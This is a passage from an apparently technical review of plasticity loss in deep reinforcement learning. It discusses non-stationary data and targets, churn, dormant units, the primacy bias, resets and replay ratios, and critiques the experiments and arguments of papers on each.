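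To test the idea, they added a penalty that projects the features onto random directions and pushes each projection towards a Gaussian of the same width. They applied it to PQN, a Q-learning agent that plays many copies of a game in parallel. Over the 57 Atari games, the area under the learning curve improved in 51, by a median of 138% and a mean of 889%. The much higher mean suggests very large relative gains in some games, probably where the original agent had scored very little. In the games they examined more closely, effective rank stayed higher and fewer units went dormant. Because one penalty changed all of these together, we cannot tell from this experiment which change raised the scores.

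Equalising the variance without enforcing the Gaussian shape helped less, and so did using isotropic distributions with heavier tails. PPO agents also improved in most games, but by less than PQN agents. Saheb Pasand and colleagues suggest that PPO may face less non-stationarity because its data is fresher and its policy and value updates are closely coupled.

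## Changing data and changing targets

An RL agent's training problem changes as the agent learns, and most explanations of plasticity loss start from this non-stationarity. Klein and colleagues consider it the most likely cause, but add that its exact role is hard to establish because its degree is hard to quantify.

An agent's training data changes with its policy. An untrained agent in Phoenix loses its ships early, so its replay buffer fills with screens from the first wave of birds. As the agent improves, it reaches later waves, and the critic has to learn from screens unlike any it has trained on. Because of bootstrapping, the targets also shift each time the target network copies the critic. This affects the whole buffer, including screens that the agent stored long ago.

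Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the true values change too. An opening screen in Phoenix is worth more to an agent that will survive ten waves than to one that will die in the first. The critic would therefore have to revise its predictions as the policy improved, even with perfect targets.

The data and the targets normally change together in deep RL, but researchers can keep one of them fixed. In offline RL, the dataset stays the same while the bootstrapped targets change. In supervised learning, researchers can add new images with correct labels, or keep the images and change the labels.

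### Both changes in one gradient

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, mathematically separate changing data from changing targets. They analyse fitted Q-iteration, a simplified form of Q-learning. The agent plays one episode of fixed length, adds it to a buffer that never discards anything, trains the critic to the minimum of its loss on the whole buffer, and repeats. The critic keeps a separate estimate for each step of the episode, so the buffer holds one transition per episode for each step.

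Suppose the agent has played $k$ episodes and we draw one of the $k$ transitions at random. The chance of drawing the newest is $1/k$. If $\mu_k$ is the distribution of the buffer and $d_k$ the newest transition, then

$$\mu_k = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mu_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k}\,d_k .$$

Let $f$ be the critic's prediction and $y_k$ the target after $k$ episodes, so that the loss is $L_k = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}[(f-y_k)^2]$. Training on this loss starts from the weights $\theta_{k-1}$ that minimised the previous one. To find the gradient at that point, we split the error into two parts:

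$$f - y_k = (f - y_{k-1}) + (y_{k-1} - y_k).$$

The first part is the error against the old targets. Its gradient over the whole buffer is $(k-1)/k$ times the gradient of the old loss plus $1/k$ times the gradient on the newest transition. The gradient of the old loss is zero at $\theta_{k-1}$, because those weights minimise it. What remains is

$$\nabla L_k(\theta_{k-1}) = \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{d_k}\big[(f-y_{k-1})^2\big] \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}\big[(y_{k-1}-y_k)\,\nabla f\big].$$

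The first term comes from the new data and the second from the movement of the targets, and only the first has the factor $1/k$. After 1,000 episodes, an error of 5 on the newest transition affects the average as much as an error of 0.005 on every transition. If the targets have meanwhile shifted by 0.1 across the buffer, the effect of that shift is about twenty times larger, assuming that the gradients of $f$ are similar in size and direction.

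Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gradient decays in proportion to $1/k$. They reach this result by setting the value beyond the end of the episode to zero, which they say removes the target term entirely. But this removes it only at the last step, where the target is the final reward. At every earlier step the target still contains a prediction for the next step, and that prediction changes from round to round. Strictly, then, the theorem covers reward prediction on a growing dataset but not the effect of bootstrapping.

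Part of the result may extend further, because if the critic for the last step barely changes in a round, the targets one step earlier also barely change, and so on back to the start of the episode. This argument requires each critic to respond smoothly to small changes in its loss, which the paper does not establish for neural networks.

The assumption that the buffer keeps growing is also an idealisation. Wu and colleagues train their Atari agents for 10 million steps with a buffer of 1 million transitions, which is full after a tenth of the run. From then on, each new transition replaces an old one and has a weight of one in a million, so the decay stops.

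The paper's second mechanism concerns the neural tangent kernel. Random initialisation gives a sufficiently wide network a full-rank kernel with probability 1, but an RL agent starts each round from the solution to the previous one, so the guarantee no longer holds. The kernel could therefore degenerate during training, though this argument doesn't prove that it must. The evidence that it does degenerate comes from measurements on trained networks, such as those of Lyle and colleagues.

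### A small gradient is not the same as lost plasticity

Wu and colleagues treat the shrinking gradient as a cause of plasticity loss, arguing that a network with a tiny initial gradient can linger near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. This may slow learning, but it does not fit the usual definition of plasticity loss, which compares the network with a newly initialised one.

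If we gave a fresh network the same buffer after 1,000 episodes, the newest transition would still make up only a thousandth of its loss. This dilution is a property of the training objective and would affect any network. The old network could also have a tiny gradient on this loss but a large one on the random targets of a sine probe, in which case it could still learn well. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient, so when the gradient shrinks evenly, the steps do not shrink by the same amount.

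A small gradient is more worrying when the loss is large, because the network still has much to correct but cannot do so. We therefore need to measure the loss as well as the gradient.

### Sampling recent experience more often

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Sample Weight Decay, is useful whether or not dilution counts as plasticity loss. It gives each stored transition a weight that falls linearly with age, from 1 down to a floor, and draws batches in proportion to the weights. For the Atari agents, the weight reaches its floor of 0.1 at an age of 72,000 steps. In a full buffer of 1 million, the most recent 72,000 transitions make up 7% of the data but about 30% of an average batch. In a buffer that kept growing, the newest transition's share would still decay like $1/k$, though it would be about ten times higher than under uniform sampling, because old transitions keep a weight of 0.1.

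They tested the method with three agents: Double DQN on three Atari games, SAC on four difficult simulated-robot tasks, and TD3, a relative of SAC with a deterministic policy, on five easier ones. They report gains of 13.7% to 30.1% in the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. On a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, SAC's average return rose from 190 with uniform sampling to 229, but the standard deviation across five runs also rose, from 8 to 37. They tried 25 combinations of decay length and floor, and all gave higher average returns than uniform sampling, between 202 and 242. The gain was largest at the highest replay ratio they tried, five updates per step.

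Reversing the method, so that older transitions had larger weights, made the gradients smaller on the running humanoid and lowered returns below those of uniform sampling. This supports the claim that the age of the data matters. The evidence about plasticity is weaker because it relies on the gradient score of Liu and colleagues. A sampling scheme that enlarges gradients could improve this score without making the network any better at learning new targets.

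Wu and colleagues also tried two other schedules. Both scored below uniform sampling, and they concluded that discarding old data too aggressively harms stability. The low scores may have another explanation. The exponential schedule reaches the floor after three steps, so it is nearly uniform sampling, and its return of 187 is close to the uniform agent's. The polynomial schedule gives a transition of age $t$ the weight $(1-t/T)^2$. With $T = 80{,}000$, this falls to zero and then rises again, reaching 132 at an age of 1 million. If the code follows the formula as printed, this agent trained mostly on its oldest data, and its poor return of 133 agrees with the reversed test. Neither schedule shows what a somewhat faster decay would do.

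### Temporary changes in the training data

Igl and colleagues tested whether changes in the training data do lasting harm after they stop. An RL agent's data may stop changing late in training, because its policy eventually settles. To imitate this without the complications of exploration, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes through the data and altered the data only during the first 1,000.

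The experiment altered the training data in three ways. In the first, the network started with a small part of the dataset and received more images after every pass, as an agent does when its policy reaches new states. In the second, every label was wrong at first and the same number were corrected after each pass, to imitate a critic with a consistent bias. The third also corrected labels gradually, but the remaining wrong labels were redrawn on every pass, to imitate a critic whose errors fluctuate. The number of updates per pass stayed the same throughout.

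All the networks ended with a training error of 0.2% or less. On test images, the network trained without alterations had an error of 14.8%, compared with 16.8% for fluctuating labels, 19.2% for consistently wrong labels and 23.4% for the growing dataset. The alterations therefore harmed generalisation, as in the later warm-starting experiments of Lee and colleagues, and 1,500 passes through clean data did not repair the damage. Changing inputs did the most harm here, but the three alterations have no common scale, so their order is weak evidence of which kind of change matters more in RL.

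Igl and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call legacy features. When the data changes, a network tends to reuse its existing features, even if they suit the new data only moderately well. They tested this by training in two stages, first for 700 passes on data that stayed partly wrong or incomplete, then for 800 passes on the full, correct dataset. To measure how useful the early features were, they also froze them after the first stage and trained only a new output layer on the correct data.

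Nearly useless features, which gave about 30% accuracy in this test, hardly affected the final result, but moderately useful ones, at about 60%, led to a marked drop. This fits the idea that training discards features that don't help but keeps those that help a little. It also rules out dead or saturated units as the main cause, since these should have done the most harm to the networks with the worst first stage. The networks with moderately useful early features ended up with representations spread over more directions, the opposite of a collapse in effective rank.

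The same researchers then applied the idea to RL. Their method, ITER, periodically trains a fresh network to imitate the current agent's outputs, then replaces the agent with it. PPO agents with ITER scored higher on unseen levels in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In one of these games, Climber, scores improved on unseen levels but not on training levels, which is consistent with the fresh network having learned better features. But Igl and colleagues acknowledge that imitation can improve a classifier's test accuracy even when the data never changes, so the gain in RL does not prove that changing data had harmed the agents.

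### Moving targets on a fixed dataset

In offline RL the data don't change, so a decline there must have another cause. Kumar and colleagues introduced effective rank to RL in 2021 and suspected that bootstrapping makes it collapse. Klein and colleagues report that Kumar's group observed this collapse in both offline and online agents. The collapse can therefore happen without new experience, though bootstrapping alone does not seem to explain it.

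Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units also accumulated in agents trained on a fixed dataset. Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that changing targets matter more than changing inputs. That inference is not quite secure, because offline agents can badly overestimate the value of actions that their dataset lacks. The resulting growth in the targets could damage a network even if the targets' constant movement did not.

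In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lyle, Rowland and Dabney defined target-fitting capacity as how well a network can fit targets from a given family of functions. The 2023 definition of plasticity is nearly the same, except that it subtracts a baseline. They attributed the loss of capacity to the succession of value functions that the network has to fit as its policy changes, and proposed a penalty that keeps part of the features close to their initial values. In a 2024 comparison by Lyle and colleagues, this penalty did not consistently beat layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights.

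### Switching between Atari games

Changes from outside can be much larger than those an agent causes itself. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a single agent play several Atari games in a repeating order, for 20 million frames at a time. The agent was Rainbow, a version of DQN with various later improvements, and it kept its weights and replay buffer when the game changed. The buffer held only 1 million frames, so for almost all of each visit it contained no data from the previous game.

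With five games in the cycle, Rainbow played reasonably well on its first visit to each. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and usually finished with a worse policy, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. Abbas and colleagues repeated the learning curve from the first visit for every later one, to represent an agent that is reset each time. Rainbow fell below this curve. The same decline appeared with ten games, with visits of 10 or 50 million frames, and in a plain DQN agent. The longest experiments took 50 days and 2 billion interactions, so the main result comes from only five runs.

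Abbas and colleagues measured how far the network's weights moved in the first half of each visit to the game Alien, relative to the first visit. By the tenth visit, this figure had fallen to 20%, compared with 75% for an agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames. The switching agent's loss had grown over the visits, but its gradients had nearly vanished, leaving almost no signal to correct its errors.

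The vanishing gradients came from inactive units. Rainbow's convolutional layers feed two branches, each with a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, where the share of units with non-zero outputs fell below 1%. The convolutional layers remained active but received little gradient, because it had to pass through these mostly inactive hidden layers.

To keep the units active, Abbas and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, which outputs both $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$. One of the two is positive unless $x$ is zero, so half of the outputs stay active. The CReLU agent matched or exceeded its earlier performance on every later visit in all five games. It was no better than the ReLU agent at learning a single game from scratch, so its advantage did not come simply from being a stronger agent. A version with half as many parameters in most layers also kept its plasticity,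 which makes extra capacity an unlikely explanation.

CReLU did not stop the agent from forgetting. The agent had to relearn each game on every visit, and its scores fell further and further behind those of an agent that played one game without interruption. An agent can therefore forget what it has learned without losing plasticity.

A new game changes the screens, rules and rewards together, so these experiments don't show which change caused the harm. A milder test switched between modes of the same game. In Breakout, performance declined over repeated visits, particularly in modes that let the player steer or catch the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on later visits and surpassed its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders, performance declined in only one mode. Smaller changes seem to do less harm, though Abbas and colleagues found it hard to tell in advance which tasks would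 count as similar.

### What happens just after an abrupt change

A 2024 experiment by Lyle and colleagues helps explain why a sudden change silences so many units. They trained a small network until it had memorised random labels for MNIST images, then reshuffled the labels and continued training with the same weights and optimiser state. Only the targets changed, so the experiment isolates their effect. Learning proceeded in two phases.

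When the labels change, the network still confidently predicts the old ones. With ten classes, about nine in ten of its confident predictions are now wrong, so the loss and its gradients are very large. The fastest way to reduce the loss is to become less confident about every image, which requires no knowledge of the new labels. Lyle and colleagues call this the erasing phase, during which the spread of the predicted probabilities over the classes increases sharply.

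Reducing confidence requires much the same change on every input, so the update to a first-layer unit's incoming weights tends to raise its weighted sum for all images or lower it for all of them. For example, a unit's sums might range from $-1$ to 2 over the training images, so that the ReLU separates some images from others. If the updates lower every sum by 2.5, the range becomes $-3.5$ to $-0.5$ and the unit is dead. If they raise every sum by 1.5, the range becomes 0.5 to 3.5 and the unit is linear. Large steps make both outcomes more likely, and statistics left over in the optimiser can make the first steps larger.

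In the next phase, which Lyle and colleagues call disentanglement, the network begins to learn the new labels. Different images now require different changes to the weights, so the gradients point in more varied directions and some units become non-linear again. Recovery depends on enough units having survived the erasing phase. If a few units fail to recover after each change of labels, their number grows over a long series of tasks, which would fit the steady decline that Abbas and colleagues saw in their switching agent.

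A jump in a critic's targets could push units in a similar way, even though a critic has no class probabilities to erase. If copying the critic's weights to the target network raises most targets by about 3, nearly all the critic's errors have the same sign, and the first updates raise nearly all its predictions together. The MNIST experiment doesn't show how often this kills or linearises units in a real agent.

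### How much the suddenness matters

If the erasing phase does the damage, the same amount of change should do less harm when it arrives in small portions. Lyle and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network that memorised random labels for CIFAR-10 images. At regular intervals during training, they drew new random labels for between 1% and 100% of the images. Each network trained for the equivalent of 40 rounds of 100,000 steps. Smaller fractions came at shorter intervals, so that every network had to learn the same total number of new labels. For example, replacing all the labels every 100,000 steps would correspond to replacing 1% of them every 1,000 steps.

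Plasticity loss was worse when a larger fraction of the images received new labels. Relabelling 1% of the images barely affected performance, but performance declined much faster at 10% and faster still at larger fractions. The trend was the same with ReLU, leaky ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), although the decline was slightly gentler with the leaky ReLU. The images never changed, so changing targets are enough to cause plasticity loss in a supervised network, and the size of each change matters as well as the total amount of change.

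When only 1% of the labels change at a time, a network starts with 99% of them right, so its accuracy could stay high for a while even if it learned slowly. Over the whole run, however, the equivalent of the full set of labels changed 40 times, and any labels the network failed to learn would have accumulated. A longer run might still have shown a decline. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which plasticity loss became evident only after a long sequence of tasks.

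The result matters for RL because most of the changes an agent causes in its own data and targets are probably closer to the 1% end. A replay buffer replaces its contents slowly, and a slowly averaged target network moves the targets a little at each step. A target network that copies the critic all at once creates larger jumps, and a switch to a new game is closer to the 100% end. But the label experiment does not test the effect of the targets' average value. Regression on targets with a large average can damage a network even when nothing changes, and a critic's targets often grow as its agent improves.

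### Whether changing targets mainly cause forgetting

Some researchers doubt that target change is the main cause of plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues report the argument of Elsayed and Mahmood, who wrote *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024). A network may need entirely new features when its inputs change, but if only the labels change, its features can remain useful and in principle it only has to update the output layer. On this view, changing inputs test plasticity, while changing targets mainly cause the network to overwrite what it has learned.

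Their remedy estimates how useful each weight is. It protects the useful weights from gradient updates to prevent forgetting, and adds random noise to the others to keep them trainable. A variant without this protection can help only against plasticity loss.

The argument holds for some label changes. If we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout a dataset, the features that separate cats from dogs are as good as before, and exchanging two sets of output weights solves the new task. The argument fails when every image gets its own random label, because features that group similar images are then of little use. Lyle and colleagues used this task, and their networks lost plasticity although the images stayed the same. Lewandowski and colleagues' ReLU networks also lost plasticity when only the labels of the MNIST images changed.

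A critic's targets change in both ways. If the values of all screens rise by the same amount, a change in the output layer's bias is enough. If the agent learns a new tactic, screens that used to have equal values may now differ, and the old features may not tell them apart. Even when changing the output layer would be enough, gradient descent updates all the layers at once, so it can damage features that did not need to change. The label experiments show that target change can cause plasticity loss. It is harder to say how much of the loss in RL agents it explains, since we don't know how many of their target changes require new features.

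### Churn

A critic's predictions also change on inputs that are not in the current batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call these uncontrolled changes churn. If an update moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the churn at an input $\bar{x}$ outside the batch is

$$f_{\theta'}(\bar{x}) - f_\theta(\bar{x}) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\bar{x})^\top (\theta' - \theta).$$

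In a step of gradient descent, the neural tangent kernel determines how much an update to one screen's value changes another's. If the kernel entry that links two screens is 0.9 times the first screen's own entry, an update that raises the first screen's value by 1 also raises the second's by 0.9, whether or not the second's value should rise.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses this link to explain how changing tasks could lead to plasticity loss. As the data and objectives keep changing, the kernel loses rank. The gradients for different inputs become more alike, so each update causes more churn and learning becomes less stable. Bootstrapping can make this worse because the critic's predictions for other states soon become targets through the target network, so churn in those predictions adds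 to the movement of the targets. Plasticity loss would then be a cause of target change as well as a result of it.

Their remedy, C-CHAIN, penalises changes in predictions for a second batch of data not used for the main update. According to their analysis, this shrinks the off-diagonal entries of the kernel and also adjusts the step size. C-CHAIN outperformed related methods on most of the 24 sequences of changing tasks they tested, which ranged from simple control problems to ProcGen games.

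Not all churn is harmful, since a network whose kernel had no off-diagonal entries could not generalise. C-CHAIN changes both the kernel and the step size, so its better scores don't show which change helped, or that churn caused the plasticity loss. Tang and colleagues say the true causal factors remain largely unknown, but *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also attributes plasticity loss to churn and a collapse in kernel rank. It proposes a layer that mixes a fixed path with a learned one.

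### Old optima as traps

*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) suggests that the best weights for one task can be a poor local optimum for the next. Some weights stay trapped there, and the network has to make larger changes to the rest. If the trapped units interfere with the new task, training suppresses their outputs, so their dormancy would be a result of being trapped. The hypothesis would also explain why penalties on the weights preserve plasticity, since they stop the network from settling too deeply into any one solution.

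It implies that plasticity loss is specific to the task. A network that has stopped learning on one problem should do well on a very different one, because its old solution is unlikely to be a local optimum there. To test this, He took value networks from PPO agents after 20 million steps and trained them on an unrelated regression problem, a made-up function of 17 random inputs with squares, sines and products. One network had many dormant units and the other, which had no activation functions, had few. Both learned the new function about as well as a randomly initialised network, and He concluded that their capacity was intact.

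The experiment changed the inputs as well as the targets. The new inputs could have revived the dormant units without any escape from a local optimum, which would be a simpler explanation. A ReLU unit is dead only with respect to the inputs it receives, so one that outputs zero for every state in a simulated robot task may well respond to random numbers. The similar scores also raise doubts about the test. If the network without activation functions stayed linear during the regression too, it should have struggled with such a non-linear target, and its success would suggest that the problem was too easy to reveal lost plasticity.

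Evidence from other experiments is mixed. The hypothesis implies that closely related tasks should cause the most trouble. Abbas and colleagues found more or less the reverse, with severe losses when the agent switched between entirely different games and little or none in two of the three games where only the mode changed. In Lyle and colleagues' 2023 probe, older networks learned more slowly but still succeeded, which does not look like being stuck in a poor optimum either. Igl and colleagues' results on legacy features fit He's account better, because early features did more harm when they were moderately useful for the new task than when they were almost useless. However, their networks fitted the training data well and fell short only on new images. A similar old task may therefore hurt generalisation most, while a very different one may do more damage to the ability to learn at all.

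## Overfitting to early data

Igl and colleagues' classifiers never fully recovered from the data they were first trained on. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues argued that RL agents have a similar problem, which they called the primacy bias, after the human tendency to generalise from the first facts we hear and pay less attention to later ones. An agent with this bias overfits its earliest experience, which damages the rest of its learning. The damage can compound, because an agent that plays badly also collects worse data.

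### The priming experiment

Nikishin and colleagues first tested an extreme case by training two SAC agents to make a simulated quadruped run. One agent followed the usual schedule of one update per environment step. The other collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then switched to the usual schedule. With a batch size of 256, a common choice for SAC, those initial updates would have used each transition about 256,000 times. The second agent failed to recover even after collecting and training on almost a million new transitions.

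Nobody trains an agent this way, so the experiment shows that early overtraining can do lasting harm but not how often it does. The buffer test is closer to practice. After an agent failed at nine updates per step, a new agent of the same design learned quickly from the failed agent's experience. Averaged over ten runs, the new agent's returns approached the best possible.

Nine updates per step therefore do not always ruin an agent. The failed agent made its first updates on a nearly empty buffer, whereas the new one started with plenty of data. This result is consistent with the primacy bias. But a new network is free of every kind of damage, so the test can't show whether the old one went wrong early or declined gradually.

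### What resets gain

If early overfitting is the problem, deleting what the network learned early should help, as long as the agent keeps its data. Nikishin and colleagues tested this with periodic resets on three agents. They reset SPR, which plays the 26 games of Atari-100k, every 20,000 steps. They reset SAC and DrQ, which control simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite, every 200,000 steps. DrQ does so from camera images. The table gives each agent's interquartile mean score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

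| Agent | What they reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC | All layers | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The gains are between 26% and 34%, though SAC's intervals with and without resets overlap. The comparison is fair to the agents without resets, because each score comes from the best of several training settings.

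Resets helped more where overfitting seemed more likely. At four updates per step, they improved SPR by over 40%, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. Resets also helped more when the targets were noisier. An agent can add up $n$ real rewards before it uses the critic's estimate, and a larger $n$ makes the target vary more from one episode to the next. Resets did nothing for SPR at $n=3$ but improved it by up to 40% at $n=20$. On some tasks, resets never helped. A simulated cheetah that already ran well lost some of its score at each reset and regained it within a few thousand steps.

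Emptying the buffer at each reset hurt performance badly, so the old data was worth keeping. Resets also helped when the new weights came from the same random seed as the original ones, so the initial weights were not the cause. Two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a penalty on large weights, could not replace resets, which is evidence against the idea that the primacy bias is ordinary overfitting.

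A reset also fixes several problems at once, so its success doesn't show which one was the cause. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained 64 versions of SAC on 14 robot tasks, with 2 or 16 updates per step. At 16 updates, resets were the most robust remedy they tried. But resets strongly affected their measures of overestimation and overfitting, often more than methods designed for these problems did.

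### Why early samples dominate

A replay buffer gives early samples more use than later ones, even when the agent samples uniformly. Let $R$ be the replay ratio and $B$ the batch size. After $t$ environment steps the buffer holds $t$ transitions, and the agent draws $RB$ of them per step, so it draws each one $RB/t$ times on average. For a transition that enters the buffer at step $i$, the expected number of draws by step $T$ is

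$$\mathbb{E}[n_i] = RB \sum_{t=i}^{T} \frac{1}{t} \approx RB \,\ln\frac{T}{i}.$$

With one update per step, a batch size of 256 and a million steps, the agent draws the sample collected at step 1,000 about 1,770 times and the one collected at step 900,000 about 27 times, compared with an average of 256. The first tenth of the data accounts for a third of all draws, and the last tenth for about half a percent. At ten updates per step, every count is ten times higher, but the proportions stay the same.

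At any given step, the agent is as likely to draw the newest transition as the oldest, so old samples do not count for more in the loss. The imbalance in these totals matters only if earlier updates have a lasting effect on the weights.

The agent may well overfit to early data, because it draws early samples many times while the buffer is still small enough for a network to memorise. It draws the sample stored at step 1,000 about 590 times before step 10,000, but it draws the sample stored at step 900,000 only two or three times in the next 9,000 steps.

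Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, prove bounds on the number of draws that follow the same logarithm. They point out that resets leave this imbalance in place because the buffer and the sampling stay the same. To test its effect on the critic, they trained SAC with ten updates per step and measured the critic's loss on each part of the buffer every 100,000 steps. Even with seven resets, the loss on the newest data spiked as training went on.

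One remedy samples old transitions less often and adds layers to the critic after each reset. Compared with resets alone, it raised the final score by 53% on a walking humanoid and 27% on a running cheetah. These figures combine the effects of both changes, so they don't show how much the sampling contributed.

The scheme also evens out the counts less than the theory might suggest. Kang and colleagues prove that if sampling weights fall exponentially with age, the expected number of times each sample is drawn stays below a constant. In practice, old data is then almost never drawn, which can harm performance, so they stop the decay at a floor. With their humanoid settings, a floor of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01% per step, the sample from step 1,000 would still be drawn about 1,270 times in the example above, and the one from step 900,000 about 43 times.

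### Error on held-out experience

A supervised model has overfitted when its error is low on the training data and high on unseen data. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied this test to critics in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They measured the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's prediction and its bootstrapped target, on transitions kept out of training.

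Li and colleagues first checked other possible reasons why SAC gets worse with more updates per step, mainly on a task in which a simulated fish swims to a target. To remove the effect of poor exploration, they recorded the data of one successful agent and fed it to new agents in the original order. The new agents still did worse with more updates per step. The same happened when they shuffled the recording so that the kind of data no longer changed during training. Changing data therefore cannot explain the failure on this task, although the bootstrapped targets still changed during training.

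With more updates per step, the error on held-out transitions rose. The error on the training data fell, except at 20 updates per step, the highest setting. Below that setting, the results fit the pattern of overfitting.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the held-out error could identify good agents. They trained agents with 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step, used one measure at a time to choose among them, and recorded how the chosen agent ranked by return. A random choice would have an average rank of 2.5. On the fish task, choosing by held-out error gave an average rank of 1.36, compared with 2.44 for training error.

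Over seven tasks, the averages were 1.61 for the held-out error and 1.70 for the training error, a gap of about two standard errors. The critic's bias relative to real returns did as well as the training error. So the held-out error seems to be a slightly better guide than the other measures in general, and a much better one on the fish task.

A further experiment used held-out error during training to choose which of five agents should act. The agents shared a buffer but had different forms of regularisation, and the method favoured the one with the lowest error. Over 13 tasks, the method's average rank was 3.15 out of seven methods, against 3.60 for the best single form of regularisation. On the fish task, selecting by training error instead tended to choose the agent with no regularisation, which did worse.

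Li and colleagues caution that their measure cannot prove overfitting, because a critic that greatly overestimates the value of unfamiliar actions would also have a large error on held-out data. Nauman and colleagues measured overfitting as the ratio of held-out to training error. They found that overestimation correlated with returns more strongly than any other quantity they tracked, except on two tasks with a simulated dog.

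### Warm-started networks

Supervised learning offers a cleaner test, because its targets do not depend on the network's own predictions. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, randomly split image datasets in half, trained a network on one half, and then continued training it on all the data. This network did consistently worse on new images than one trained on all the data from the start.

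Both halves came from the same source, so the kind of image and the labelling rule stayed the same between phases. The difference was that the network had started with too little data. The gap was larger when the first portion was smaller. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, showed no significant damage. Its loss has no separate local minima, so its starting point matters little.

Lee and colleagues showed that a small first dataset and wrong early labels each reduce test accuracy on their own. The drop was substantial for a convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of varied photographs, and much smaller for a simple network on handwritten digits.

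*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* suggests that warm-started networks generalise poorly because they fail to overwrite their early features. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only later generalises. The paper conjectures that the same change of features drives both grokking and recovery from overfitting to early data. Raising the effective learning rate to encourage this change improved generalisation in warm-started networks and RL agents.

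*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* extends the idea to pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) imitated it with a digit classifier, which they pretrained on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then trained by RL with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They tracked its abilities by measuring how often it got an image right at least once in several tries.

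This figure fell when they started from the pretrained network but not from random weights. More lopsided pretraining made the rare digits slower to learn and left more of the weights unchanged. Training mostly on rare digits helped until the classifier began to forget the common ones.

Some of this is forgetting, and the pretraining data was unbalanced rather than scarce. The experiment therefore supports the broader claim that early training of any kind can restrict what a network learns later.

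### The critic and the first phase of training

In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) trained DrQ-v2, an agent that learns robot control from camera images, with resets, with data augmentation, with both and with neither. Resets improved performance markedly without augmentation, but helped only slightly or did harm with it. Augmentation alone beat resets alone. Ma and colleagues conclude that augmentation preserves plasticity, but it is also a standard remedy for overfitting, so the result fits the primacy bias equally well.

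"Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning" divided the agent into an encoder, which processes the images, an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic. Data augmentation kept the share of active units in the critic close to that of a fresh network but made little difference to the encoder and the actor. To test whether poor image features were the problem, the study replaced the encoder with a frozen one pretrained on photographs, and augmentation still helped by a wide margin. Applying plasticity injection to the actor and the critic separately also pointed to the critic as the bottleneck.

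The timing of augmentation also mattered. Ma and colleagues switched it on or off partway through training. Once the critic had recovered its active units early on, it kept its plasticity without further augmentation, but it did not recover if augmentation started too late. This agrees with the priming experiment, though the obstacle may have been inactive units, which are a different fault from overfitting.

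Ma and colleagues used the finding to set the replay ratio. Their agent makes few updates per step at first and more once the critic's share of active units has recovered. It learned more from the same amount of experience than agents with a fixed ratio. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, also divide learning into phases, one of memorisation and one of reorganisation. They identify these by tracking the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to its weights. Their method alters selected weights to keep early experience from dominating, and it outperformed their baselines on DeepMind Control tasks.

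### Does a high replay ratio cause the loss or amplify it?

More updates per environment step help up to a point. In *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026), SAC's average return after 500,000 steps rose from 191 at a replay ratio of 1 to 255 at 4 and 294 at 8, then fell to 162 at 32.

D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, used resets to raise this limit. Their agents made about ten times more updates than usual and scored much higher on Atari-100k and the DeepMind Control Suite. They argue that a high replay ratio makes a network lose its ability to learn before enough data has arrived. They therefore reset more often at higher ratios, which suggests that the damage depends more on the number of updates than on the number of environment steps. The network also needs enough updates between resets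 to relearn. When Maheshwari and colleagues reset SAC agents trained at one update per step, the agents collapsed almost immediately.

Klein and colleagues doubt that a high replay ratio is the main cause of plasticity loss. They think it amplifies a loss that occurs anyway. Their main evidence is the standard Double DQN agent, which loses plasticity in Phoenix and Space Invaders with only one update every four steps.

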